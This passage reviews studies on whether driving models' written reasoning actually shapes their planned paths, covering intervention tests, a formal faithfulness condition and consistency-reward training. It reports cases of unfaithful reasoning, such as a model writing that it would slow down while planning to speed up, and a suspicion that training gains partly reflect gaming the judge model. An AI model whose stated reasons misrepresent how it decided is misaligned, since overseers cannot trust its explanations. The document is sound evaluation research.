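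- The green light is active, because the car would be moving differently now if the light had been absent for the past two seconds.
- The pedestrian is dormant. She isn't affecting the car, but could do so within half a second by stepping into the road.
- The parked car is a distractor, because it neither affects the car nor could plausibly do so in that time.

With $S$ for the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading, an object $X$ is active if

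$$S(\text{scene}) \neq S(\text{scene without } X).$$

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about recorded drives, some about what affects the car and others about what would happen if something changed. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the objects, and human reviewers checked every scene, correcting 46% of them.

Cosmos-Reason-2, the best of 13 models, answered 70.6% of questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, one of four results below chance. Some low scores are partly due to formatting, because the scoring software counts answers it can't read as wrong. But Alpamayo-1.5 was right on only 17% of one set of yes-or-no questions about distractors, which suggests that it often treats irrelevant objects as relevant.

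Chembu and colleagues found no relation between a model's accuracy on these questions and the error of its planned paths ($r = -0.1$). But with only 13 models, the 95% interval is about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong relation in either direction is still possible. The models also differ in how they produce paths, and some aren't built for driving.

Comparing models also can't show whether a model's text influences its planned path. The labels describe what affected the recorded car, which a person was driving. A model could correctly name the green light as the reason that car kept going, even if the path it planned depended only on the car's current speed.

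The benchmark also asks models to plan for a changed scene, for example as if the light had been red. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of these cases. This is weak evidence that Orion ignores language in normal driving, because the images still showed the original scene. A driving model should usually follow its camera images over a sentence that contradicts them.

### Conflicting results for Alpamayo-1.5

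Chembu and colleagues also tested the influence of text directly, in a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives, calling for caution, emergency braking, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. They repeated the test with the images hidden, the car's past movements hidden, and both hidden.

Alpamayo-1.5's path did not visibly change in response to any of the five texts in any condition. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to respond to the texts once the images were hidden. Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning is essentially decorative, whereas Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of the reasoning changed the path.

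One obvious difference is that Chembu and colleagues judged plotted paths from a single scene by eye, while Manalu and colleagues measured distances and averaged them over 349 scenes. A shift of 0.6 m is hard to see on a path tens of metres long, and an average of 0.6 m could come from large shifts in a few scenes and almost none in the rest.

The choice of scene may also affect the results. When a car is already accelerating towards a green light, there is little reason to do anything else, but the KAIST scenes include stopped trucks and pedestrians, where more than one manoeuvre may be reasonable. The KAIST edits also changed a decision in the model's own sentence, and the edited sentence may be closer to what the model normally writes than a whole new rationale would be.

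None of this fully explains what happened when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's past movements. That left the text as the only description of the scene, yet "brake" and "accelerate" still led to the same path. The KAIST and VLADriveBench results contradict the idea that the motion module never uses the text, but the replacement text may never have reached the module. Manalu and colleagues checked their own procedure by feeding the model its unedited text in the same way. Chembu and colleagues report no condition in which text changed Alpamayo-1.5's path, so their result can't show whether the module received the replacement text and didn't use it, or never received it.

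The KAIST result is therefore the stronger evidence on whether the text can influence the path. The studies agree, however, that the model does not need the text. Deleting it had almost no effect in the KAIST study, and planning scores rose slightly when Wagner and colleagues hid it from the motion module.

Correlations can't resolve the disagreement. *Lost in Fog* (2026) damaged Alpamayo-R1's camera input in eight ways. The kinds of damage that changed the stated reason more often also caused larger path errors ($r = 0.99$), but worse images could easily have caused both the changed reasons and the path errors.

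Text can influence other models much more strongly. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), replacing only the reasoning text of a model that reasons before acting cut its navigation score from 72.14% to 11.84%. On a separate path-planning task, where the replacement texts gave directions less consistently, the average path error rose only from 1.83 m to 2.00 m. An evaluator who looked only at average path error could miss a large effect on the direction a model chooses.

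### A formal condition for faithful reasoning

In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues defined a driving model's reasoning as functional if it improves driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its path.

They divide the text into a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a manoeuvre ($z_3$). When a fallen tree blocks the lane, these might be "a tree blocks our lane and the next lane is clear", "change lanes to pass the tree" and "lane change left". With $o$ for the observation and $a$ for the path, faithful reasoning has to form a chain in which each step depends only on the one before:

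$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3).$$

In an ordinary model, the path can also depend directly on $o$. The formal condition rules this out by requiring that a change to the text carry through to the path. If an evaluator replaces the manoeuvre with $z_3'$, then

$$p\bigl(a \mid \text{do}(z_3 = z_3'),\, o, z_1, z_2\bigr) = p(a \mid z_3').$$

If $z_3'$ is "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, whatever the cameras show.

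Taken literally, this is too strict for a real car. The words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is, so a motion module that received only those words would have to turn without knowing the kerb's position. A more practical condition would let the text determine the manoeuvre and the images determine its exact shape.

Foutter and colleagues don't optimise this condition directly, because that would require controlled edits during training. They check consistency instead. For five pairs of steps, such as the scene and its description or the justification and the path, a judge decides whether the later step fits the earlier one. Let $R$ be 1 if a pair fits and 0 if it doesn't. The text passes only if the product over all the pairs in the set $C$ is 1:

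$$F = \prod_{(u,v) \in C} R(u,v).$$

They sketch a proof that a model meeting the formal condition always passes if the judge is perfect. Each step depends only on the one before, so it must fit that step. Steps further apart must also fit each other, because the earlier one influences the later one through the steps between them. Every $R$ is therefore 1, and so is their product.

Consistency between a model's stated reasons and its planned path is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could choose a lane change from the images alone and then write an explanation about the tree that is perfectly consistent with that choice.

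Even the "necessary" half holds only if a step caused by another also makes sense in light of it, which the sketch assumes. A model that wrote "accelerate" whenever its justification mentioned an obstacle would fail the check, even though its choice depended entirely on that text.

### Training for consistency

Before training their own model, Foutter and colleagues examined whether better driving comes with better reasoning. On 200 scenes, they compared two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene. The researchers then compared these judgments with the path errors.

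Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the newer version's text was better than the older version's. But the newer version often planned better paths when its text was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. Foutter and colleagues call the connection between text quality and path quality inconclusive because dividing the 200 scenes into several groups left some groups small. The comparison also doesn't test whether the text influences the path, since a model could follow a badly written reason or ignore a good one.

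They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge the five pairs. Its training labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four people on 87–95% of judgments, depending on the pair. Reinforcement learning rewarded a driving model for a small path error, consistency as judged by Pinocchio, and the right format. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on US roads.

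| Training | Path error | Path fits justification | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Reward including Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Adding Pinocchio raised full consistency by 18 points compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, but it also raised path error by about 4%. Its gain was only 4 points compared with matching expert reasoning, which was better at describing the scene. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final models, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that Gemini rates highly.

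As with the phone agents trained for consistency, these scores can't show whether training increased the text's influence on the path. Repeating the KAIST edits before and after training would test this.

Rewarding agreement between text and path may weaken a model's reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points lower on CausalDriveBench than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its starting point. They suspect that a reward for matching reasoning to the path discouraged correct reasoning about unusual situations. This is a hypothesis, because they compared only three models trained with reinforcement learning, and those models differed in other ways too.

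Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most with rare hazards. They used an image editor to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene, the model trained only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up, while the Pinocchio-trained model braked.

Overall, they report that the Pinocchio-trained model responded to the hazard in both its text and its path, with the two in agreement, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5. The rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five and three of the 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's text responded appropriately in 12 scenes and its path in 21. If the two were independent, both would do so in about 12 × 21 / 66 ≈ 4 scenes, so five is very little evidence that the text and the path were related.
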